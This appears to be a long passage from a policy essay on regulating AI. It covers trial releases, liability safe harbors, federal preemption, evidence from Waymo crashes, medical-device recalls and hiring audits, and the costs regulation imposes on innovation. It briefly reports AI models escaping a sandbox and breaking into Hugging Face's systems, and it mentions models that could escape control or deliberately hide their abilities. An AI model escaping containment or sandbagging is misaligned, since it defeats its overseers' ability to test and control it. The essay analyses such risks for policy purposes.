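The change doesn't show that liability is unnecessary. In the 2026 version the system already exists, so the model can't show whether liability would have led the developer to build a safer one. A legislator who worries about both overconfidence and reckless design has a reason to require approval for releases and to use liability to encourage safer design, although optimistic developers will respond to liability less than they should.

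Guerreiro and colleagues think Europe's approach is closer to their policy and America's is closer to liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly expects tort law to govern most frontier development until "anemic" advance regulation improves. But Guerreiro and colleagues overstate how close Europe is to their policy, because a general-purpose model can go on sale there without anyone's approval.

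### A trial release in numbers

Suppose releasing a model is worth $10 billion, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous and would do $100 billion in harm before anyone could withdraw it. The expected value of immediate release is $10 billion − 20% × $100 billion, or −$10 billion, compared with $0 for a ban.

A trial on 1 percent of users costs $1 billion and reveals whether the model is dangerous. There is an 80 percent chance that the model is safe and goes on to full release, which adds $8 billion to the trial's expected value. If the model is dangerous, the trial does 1 percent of the harm of a full release, or $1 billion. The chance of this is 20 percent, so the expected harm is $0.2 billion. The trial's expected value is therefore $8 billion − $1 billion − $0.2 billion, or $6.8 billion.

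People who disagree widely about the risk can still agree on the trial, because it is better than immediate release if the chance of danger is above 1.1 percent and better than a ban if the chance is below 82 percent. But a developer that put the chance at 1 percent would release the model at once, even if it expected to pay for all the harm, because it would expect to make $9 billion from immediate release and $8.89 billion from a trial.

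The trial is valuable mainly because it limits the harm. Bad medical advice does less damage when fewer people receive it. But a model that escapes its developer's control, or helps a single trial user make a pathogen, could do the full $100 billion in harm during the trial:

| Policy | Harm depends on number of users | Trial can cause the full harm |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
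| Ban | $0 | $0 |
| Trial, then a decision | $6.8 billion | −$13 billion |

The ban is the better option in the second case. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly conclude that the regulator should forbid irreversible releases whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefits. The trial and the ban are equally good if a dangerous model has a 35 percent chance of doing the full harm during a trial.

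If the trial misses a dangerous model, the full release that follows causes a loss of $90 billion. So even a trial that does little harm itself must detect at least 62 percent of dangerous models to be better than a ban.

Making a trial both safe and informative is hard. Restricting it to trusted users makes a catastrophe less likely but reveals less about misuse, because trusted users won't try to build weapons. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a trial release. In that project, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations in April 2026. They could learn how well the model found flaws in their software, but not what criminals would do with it.

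### What passing a test does in court

A legislature can decide that passing a safety test has no effect in a later lawsuit, counts as evidence of care, creates a presumption of care that victims must rebut, or makes the developer immune. In US negligence cases, following a safety rule usually counts as evidence of care but doesn't prove the developer was careful. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, created a presumption of reasonable care for developers that met its requirements, though only the state attorney general could sue under it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would give developers immunity from many suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the systems work and where they fail, but the systems would not have to pass a safety test.

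In the United States, whether patients can sue over a medical device depends partly on how the FDA reviewed it. They can generally sue over a device that reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. But the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal law blocks most state claims over devices with full premarket approval, partly because the FDA reviews the safety of those devices in much more depth.

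Suppose a developer passes a required test with a model that still has a 2 percent chance of doing $1 billion in harm. Another safeguard costs $3 million and would cut the chance to 0.5 percent, preventing $15 million of expected harm. Under negligence, installing it removes all liability. The chances of winning below are invented, and apply only to negligence:

| Effect of passing the test | Victims' chance of winning if the safeguard is missing | Safeguard saves the developer, under negligence | Safeguard saves the developer, under strict liability |
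|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $12 million | $15 million |
| Evidence of care | 40% | $8 million | $15 million |
| Presumption of care | 10% | $2 million | $15 million |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, a presumption of due care is enough to make the developer leave out the $3 million safeguard. Under strict liability, the same presumption has no effect because taking care is not a defense. A legislator who wants to combine strict liability with a safe harbor therefore has to specify what the safe harbor gives the developer, such as a limit on damages.

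Immunity also changes what the test should require. In the example with two developers, if installing the basic safeguard gave a developer immunity, the high-risk developer would install nothing more, and the net benefit would fall from $12 million to $8 million. The regulator would have to require both safeguards from everyone, which would produce a net benefit of $10 million.

Safe harbors make more sense as a reward for voluntary tests than for compulsory ones, which developers have to take anyway. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have offered certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits to persuade them to seek certification from private bodies. A narrow safe harbor would do less damage than a broad one. It could cover only the dangers that the test examined, since a model that passes a weapons test may still encourage a user's suicide. It could also lapse if the developer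 had hidden evidence or later learned of a problem.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, protects verifiers more than developers. After a catastrophe, people could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, so a company that lost $2 billion could not sue. Injured people would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, a higher standard than civil courts normally apply, and could not demand the verifier's documents until the verifier had a chance to seek dismissal. A verifier that met its legal obligations could not be held liable. Some protection is reasonable, because a small verifier could never pay for a catastrophe and might otherwise refuse the work. The summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no similar protection for developers, so a good assessment would probably help a developer only as evidence of care.

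### Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress faces a similar choice when it decides whether federal law should displace state law. If following the federal rule exempts a developer from stricter state rules, the federal rule works like immunity, and Congress has to get it right because states can't add to it. If states can set stricter rules, the federal rule is only a minimum.

In June 2026 Representatives Trahan and Obernolte proposed displacing state laws for three years, Roll Call reported. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that preemption drew substantial criticism to their draft, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act that followed in July is limited to catastrophic risk, but its preemption has no end date:

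| State law | Under the July text |
|---|---|
| Duty to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk | Displaced |
| Outside audits of those plans | Displaced |
| Reports to the state on safety incidents | Displaced |
| Certification or other outside approval before release, because of catastrophic risk | Displaced |
| General laws that don't target AI developers, such as negligence | Preserved |
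| Rules for hospitals, employers and other deployers | Preserved, if they put no duties on developers |
| Laws protecting children from harm by AI | Preserved |
| Rules for the state's own purchase and use of AI | Preserved |
| Ban on training above a compute limit | Unclear |

The text bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it is already in force. Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but courts don't have to follow the summary. The clause also covers only disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. Read literally, it would block a state from requiring a safety plan but not from banning large training runs, although a court might strike down such a ban for obstructing the federal law.

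State attorneys general could still sue developers for violating the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's lawsuit on hold.

Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place, making the federal rules a minimum. A Senate bill text from Sen. Blackburn's office combines an evaluation program in which participation is mandatory, liability for developers and deployers, and a preemption clause.

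The Office of Rep. Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. If 50 states each required a separate $2 million annual audit, a developer would pay $100 million a year for mostly redundant checks. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $500 million. So far this cost is mostly hypothetical, because the three state frontier laws are nearly identical. A better argument for a national rule is that one state's weak rules could allow a catastrophe that harms people in all the others.

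The main argument for state laws is that they let the country try a rule before everyone has to follow it. Suppose a rule is equally likely to gain or lose the country $10 billion a year. Adopting it nationally right away is worth nothing on average, but trying it in one state first and adopting it nationally only if it works is worth about $5 billion a year once the trial ends.

State-by-state experimentation works well for rules on how AI is used. If Ohio makes hospitals test sepsis tools on their own patients and Indiana does not, researchers can compare the two states. It works less well for rules on how models are built, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. A California rule that changed how a model was trained would also affect people in Texas, so researchers would have no comparison group, and a mistake would affect the whole country. That favors a national rule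 for frontier developers and state rules for deployers, which is roughly the division in the July text.

But this division makes sense only if the national rule exists and the government enforces it. State laws also guard against a federal regulator that does little. The July text doesn't delay preemption until the federal system is working. If the bill became law in July 2027, it would cancel Illinois's outside audits six months before they were due to start, while the first IVO report might not arrive until September 2029. The federal bill's ordinary compliance audits could begin sooner. Congress could avoid any gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

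## Checking whether the rules reduce harm

A company can follow a safety rule without making anyone safer, so counting completed recalls can overstate how well the rules work. In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by mid-November, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars. But most of the known violations happened after the fix was supposedly complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked.

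Completed recalls, filed reports and finished tests are evidence that companies complied with a rule. To show that the rule reduced harm, researchers have to estimate how many people would have been hurt without it, usually by finding a comparable group that the rule didn't cover. So far, most evidence on AI rules concerns compliance, and the best evidence on whether safety rules reduce harm comes from older technologies.

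### Liability, car standards and drug approval

US states changed their medical malpractice laws at different times, so researchers can compare patients in states that changed their laws with patients in states that did not. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod made this comparison using US birth records from 1989 to 2001. Complications of labor became more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering, but less common after states limited joint and several liability, under which one defendant can owe the whole loss. A likely reason for the decrease is that careless doctors could no longer leave hospitals to pay so much of the damages.

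Later studies disagree about whether caps on damages make care worse. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable problems in hospitals gradually increased in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that did not. Frakes and Jena (2016) found no such decline in quality, but did find signs that care improved where states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. All three studies are limited because states choose when to change their laws and may do so because of trends that also affect patients.

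The evidence on liability in general is even less clear. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found that changes in state liability law, most of which limited lawsuits, were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But they counted almost every kind of accidental death except road deaths, so they could not tell whether any particular product had become safer or cheaper.

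These findings apply best to AI tools in hospitals, where there are many similar patients and families know who treated their relative. They apply less well to frontier developers, because there are few of them and people harmed by a model may never learn which one was involved.

Car safety standards have a better record. NHTSA estimates that the technologies associated with its standards saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. This overstates the effect of the rules, because it includes cars whose makers installed the technology before the rules required it. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared versions of the same car models with and without electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, and found that it cut the risk of a fatal crash by about a third. The comparison is clean, but it also measures the effect of the technology,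 not of the later rule requiring it.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav came closer to measuring a rule's effect by using the different dates of state seat belt laws. They found that belt use reduced deaths, but by much less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence for the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that belted drivers take more risks. Seat belts address a well-understood cause of death, and engineers could test them in crashes before they became compulsory. Regulators don't understand the risk of a model escaping its developer's control as well, and they have no comparable test for it.

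Drug approval is harder to study because the 1962 law applied to the whole United States at once. Researchers have instead studied the effects of FDA review speed and deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons. The confidence interval was wide (1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed the data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the same year that faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting useful drugs to patients sooner, and lost at most 56,000 through unsafe drugs.

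The deadline study is a reason to worry about rushed tests of frontier models, such as GPT-5.5, which SecureBio had eight days to test. But the comparison is rough, because a drug trial measures the same kind of harm that patients would later suffer, while a frontier test mostly measures abilities that someone might misuse.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

The strongest evidence about harm from any AI system concerns Waymo's cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crashes involving Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Companies report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

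The analysis began with 1,692 federal records, which described 977 separate incidents. Removing those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving left 736, of which only 22 percent seemed serious enough to report. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, 68 percent fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent.

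The main weakness is the subjective judgment about which crashes to count. Insurance claims avoid that problem and give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparative study over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. However, Waymo staff took part in that study.

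Neither comparison can show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Human drivers would have caused only about half a death in 50 million miles, so one would expect no deaths over that distance even if the cars were no safer than human drivers.

IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile for driverless cars than for human drivers, but part of that difference may arise because empty cars have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44 percent when only occupied cars are counted, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the 38-point gap.

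Jang covered every company that files federal reports, not just Waymo, by comparing types of crash instead of crashes per mile. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This comparison can't show whether the other companies' cars crash more or less often than human drivers do, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

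The crash data do not show that regulation made driverless cars safer. California requires permits for these cars, while Arizona required much less during the study. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent below it in San Francisco. San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on, so this difference is not evidence that California's permits cause crashes. A study of the permits' effect would need to compare similar streets under different rules.

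The federal reporting rule made these studies possible, although its data are poor. For example, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight, so towing is not a reliable sign of a serious crash. A frontier reporting rule could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to report how much people use each model, as well as what went wrong.

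### Recalls of AI medical devices

Two studies have examined whether devices with more testing are recalled less often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to FDA recall records and found that 60 had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. About 43 percent of recall events came within a year of clearance, which suggests that monitoring matters most soon after clearance.

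*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, mostly the same ones. Makers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But they also recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of those that are software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance with one. Both estimates are so uncertain that testing may have made no difference.

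Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of harm, because a recall shows that someone found a fault, not that the fault hurt a patient. A maker that monitors its device closely will find more faults, so a low recall rate can mean either good devices or poor monitoring. Epic's first sepsis model performed badly for years without a recall because it was never an FDA-cleared device.

There is little direct evidence of how AI medical devices affect patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that only half of the devices had a published clinical study when the FDA authorized them, and that 2 percent of those studies were randomized trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts only three devices that researchers have tested to see whether patients do better.

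### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices from 13, both less than 5 percent.

That doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer that publishes nothing may be violating the law, may not use such a tool, or may be reading the definition narrowly. City officials have not checked compliance thoroughly either: they found one violation among 32 companies, and when the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they identified at least 17 possible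 ones.

The audits themselves reveal little about discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, but the city's law lets employers keep using a tool whatever its ratios are.

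Missing data make even good ratios doubtful. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Under this worst-case assumption, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if the missing applicants resembled the others. A few auditors didn't use real applicants, and at least one generated scores with a random number function.

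So after more than a year there was weak evidence on compliance and none on whether employers had stopped rejecting people because of race or sex. Researchers could find out by sending matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and in a similar city without the law. Economists have long used this method to study discrimination by people.

### Product changes after chatbot lawsuits

Chatbot companies have changed their products after families sued them. Character.AI announced new safety features for minors after the Florida mother sued it in October 2024. A year later it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month.

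The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but other pressures came at nearly the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies, and parents testified in the Senate. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Without a similar company for comparison that faced the other pressures but no lawsuit, nobody can say how much of the change was due to liability.

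It is even harder to tell whether the changes protected anyone. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave acceptable responses in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. This result is useful for assessing the product, but the company chose both the test and the standard for an acceptable response. Teenagers who leave one chatbot may also move to one with weaker safeguards, and the first company's figures would not show this.

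### The first year of frontier rules

Under California's SB 53, developers have published safety frameworks and reports on new models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policies, so it is fair to judge the law after a year by how much evidence it has generated.

The public has seen almost no information about incidents. Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and nobody can get them through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may be nearly empty, even though models broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

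KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the break-in at Hugging Face, because the state's AI law covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes safety tests like the one OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, later called the omission a mistake. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI then chose to disclose its part.

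There is also little evidence about enforcement. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, which would violate SB 53. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Companies can also make compliance easier by promising less. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. A developer that fully follows a weaker framework will have a better compliance record than one that sometimes falls short of a strict one.

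The EU code of practice has produced even less information. Most leading American developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office but have to publish at most a summary. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the code's first year mainly shows what companies will do voluntarily.

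These gaps are common elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### How long a fair test would take

Suppose two groups of hospitals are alike except that one has to follow a new rule. The group without the rule has 20 serious AI incidents a year and the group with it has 15. Random variation could easily produce a gap of five in a single year. For counts like these, the number of years needed to detect the difference is about

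(1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 + 15) ÷ (20 − 15)² = 11

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Both are conventional. The time needed depends heavily on how common the incidents are and how well the rule works:

| Incidents a year without the rule | Incidents a year with it | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 1.1 |
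| 20 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 18 | 74 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 110 |

Eleven years is far too long for this technology. Developers release new models every few months, so by the end of the study nobody would still be using the systems it covered. Including ten times as many hospitals would shorten the study to about 13 months. That is feasible for a sepsis tool, but there are too few frontier developers to expand a study of them in the same way.

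The study also has to count incidents the same way in both groups. Suppose 15 incidents a year occur with the rule and 20 without it. If the rule includes a duty to report, investigators might learn of 90 percent of incidents where it applies and only 50 percent elsewhere. They would record 13.5 incidents a year with the rule and 10 without it, so a rule that cut harm by 25 percent would appear to have raised it by 35 percent. To avoid this, investigators need a source that doesn't depend on the rule, such as patient records or insurance claims.

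Finally, the groups being compared have to be alike before the rule starts. The best way to ensure this is to choose at random who faces the rule first. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected companies in dangerous industries for inspection, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared the inspected companies with similar ones that were not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected companies. An agency that can inspect only some hospitals or employers each year could choose them by lottery and measure the effect of its inspections at little extra cost.

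### Catastrophes

Studies of this kind cannot measure a rule's effect on catastrophic harm. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. By the same formula, detecting the difference would require observing two worlds, identical except for the rule, for about 4,700 years.

A decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the rule worked. The chance of such a decade is 95.1 percent with the rule and 90.4 percent without it. Someone who initially gave the rule a 50 percent chance of being effective should end the decade at about 51 percent. The same applies to a moratorium on development.

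Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so tracking them helps a little in checking whether a rule works. But they are evidence about catastrophes only if the two have similar causes. A rule might prevent many small chatbot failures and do nothing about a model that deliberately hides its abilities.

### Measures that change sooner

Regulators can learn faster by counting flaws instead of injuries. For each model, outside testers could record how many serious flaws they found, how many the developer fixed before release, how many came back in a later version, and how many hours it took to find a new universal jailbreak. If testers find hundreds of flaws a year, a 25 percent change in that number would be visible in about a year.

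The flaws that testers miss matter most, and two teams working separately can estimate how many there are. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team therefore found 40 percent of the flaws the first team found. If it also found 40 percent of all flaws, there are 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50, in total. The teams found 38 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain undetected. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. A regulator could check it by planting known flaws in a test version and seeing how many each team catches.

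Indirect measures of safety, such as a count of fixed flaws, can mislead if they don't predict harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden death. A randomized trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Similarly, developers could raise the count by fixing many trivial flaws while leaving the dangerous ones, particularly if the law rewarded them for the total. Independent testers should therefore grade the severity of each flaw before the developer knows the grade will count.

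Changes to the safety frameworks are another early sign. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify significant changes within 30 days, and *Silent Revision* (2026) is an attempt to measure undisclosed changes.

### Using the dates of state laws

The seat belt study worked because states acted at different times. The frontier laws are also staggered, and Illinois's outside audits will not begin until January 2028. But people in every state use the same models, so researchers would have to compare developers instead of residents.

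The audits will apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones can serve as the comparison group. Suppose that in 2027 outside testers find an average of 12 serious unfixed flaws per new model from large developers and 14 per new model from smaller ones. In 2028 the averages are 6 and 11. The average fell by six for large developers and by three for smaller ones, so the estimated effect of the audits is three fewer flaws per model. Subtracting the smaller developers' improvement removes the effect of anything that helped both groups, such as better safety research.

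The number of developers is small, but comparing them can still be informative. If there were five in each group and every large developer improved more than every smaller one, chance alone would produce that result once in 252 times. The bigger problem is that the groups differ in other ways. A large developer might improve in 2028 because of more lawsuits rather than the audits. A smaller developer might also copy a large one's methods, which would hide part of the audits' effect.

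The comparison also needs a baseline from before the audits start, which requires the same testers to examine both groups' models during 2027. The developers' own reports won't be enough to reconstruct that baseline later. Congress could also prevent the comparison by displacing the Illinois audits before they start.

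## Measuring what the rules cost development

A rule that reduces harm can still cost more than it is worth. Compliance spending is the easiest cost to measure, because it appears in company accounts as payments to auditors, lawyers and testers. Rules can also delay products, lead companies to drop them or keep smaller firms out of the market, so people lose the benefit of products they would have used.

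Rules can also price people out of a service, a loss that is easy to overlook because no company's accounts would record it. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, imagine a passenger whose airline owes him $50 for a canceled flight. A lawyer would charge $500, so he has little reason to sue, but an AI tool that drafts the claim for $10 makes it worth pursuing. If the law required a lawyer to check everything the tool wrote, he might be priced out again. The example illustrates what could happen but doesn't measure how many people such rules have affected.

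Adding all these costs together would be a mistake, because some are transfers. If a delay costs a developer $100 million in sales but its customers spend $80 million of that on a rival's model, most of the developer's loss is a transfer to the rival.

A development moratorium would impose all five costs in some form:

| Cost | Targeted rules | Development moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | Tests, audits and reports | Mostly proof that nobody is training a forbidden model |
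| Delay | Usually days to months for each product | As long as the moratorium lasts |
| Projects dropped | Those that fail the tests or can't cover the extra expense | Every model above the limit |
| Smaller firms kept out | Those that can't afford the fixed costs | Those that don't yet have a model above the limit |
| Benefits users lose | Those of the delayed or dropped products | Those of all the more capable models |

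The fourth row is a problem for anyone who supports a moratorium because they distrust large AI companies. Those companies could keep selling their existing models, while the law would forbid newcomers from building equally capable ones.

### Why liability sometimes encourages invention

The evidence is mixed on whether liability stops innovation, as companies often warn it will. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. At their average level, liability costs raised research intensity by 15 percent. Their effect on new products was positive at low to moderate levels and negative at very high ones. The study compared companies instead of following a change in the law, so part of the pattern may arise because makers of risky products do more research anyway.

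A simple example can produce the same pattern. Suppose a product earns $20 million before damages, and its maker could spend $4 million to develop a safer design that cuts expected damages by 70 percent:

| Expected damages with the old design | Most profitable choice | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Keep the old design | $19 million |
| $10 million | Develop the safer design | $13 million |
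| $100 million | Drop the product | $0 |

The research is worth its cost when expected damages are between about $6 million and $53 million. Above that range, even the safer design loses money. Dropping the product may then be the right result, but not if courts award damages greater than the harm or if users gain much more from the product than they pay for it.

Liability can also stop invention when it falls on a supplier that earns little from the risky use. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with such implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants, and suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market. A supplier that earns $200,000 a year from implant makers has no reason to accept even a 1 percent annual chance of $50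 million in legal costs.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the rest. The comparison left out jaw and breast implants, so the fall does not just reflect the products that had failed. US firms' implant patenting also declined relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but do not subtract any benefit from fewer faulty implants.

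A frontier developer is in a similar position when a start-up builds a hospital tool on its model. If the start-up pays $100,000 a year and a missed case of sepsis could cost the developer millions, the developer may forbid medical uses. The AI LEAD Act would increase that risk, because courts would dismiss most deployers from a case if the developer could pay. But a complete exemption like the one for polymer suppliers would go too far. DuPont sold a raw material, whereas an AI developer designs the model and can often make it safer.

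Lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced major litigation over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after it ended. Applications for other types of device showed no such decline, patenting did not slow, and devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer.

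Lawyers' advice may cause part of the delay, since plaintiffs in some states can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. If every state excluded that evidence, an AI developer could fix a flaw during a lawsuit without weakening its defense.

### Drug approval after 1962

The best-known evidence on the cost of requiring approval before release comes from the 1962 US drug law. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs based on new chemicals each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict about 41 a year without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He also found that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a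 net cost equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. That calculation left out any gain in safety, although the thalidomide disaster had helped persuade Congress to act.

Peltzman's method counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious anyway, and scientists may already have made the easiest discoveries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas addressed this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had a similar industry but looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. Their fuller estimates suggest that the US law multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which explains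 more than a third of the increase. The law was therefore expensive, but Peltzman probably overestimated its effect.

Approving a frontier model would probably cost less than approving a drug if it relied on a few weeks of tests, since drug trials take years. If officials demanded years of evidence before each release, the drug law would be a better guide to the cost.

Dropped projects are not always a loss. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a 2007 US law that made drug companies disclose detailed trial results. Companies then suspended more projects and started fewer, mainly because they had learned from competitors' failures. Some of the abandoned drugs would presumably have failed anyway. If AI developers had to publish their failed safety methods, a rival might cancel a hopeless project, and anyone who simply counted canceled projects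 would wrongly treat this as harm.

### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. It is a useful precedent for AI rules because it affected thousands of small technology companies at once.

INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study of venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. The monthly number of deals in EU companies fell by 26.1 percent relative to US companies, and by 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

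A relative decline can exaggerate the loss if investors move their money from one region to the other. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and investors move ten from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 deals and America has 110. That is 18 percent fewer deals than America, although Europe lost only 10 percent of its own deals and the total did not change.

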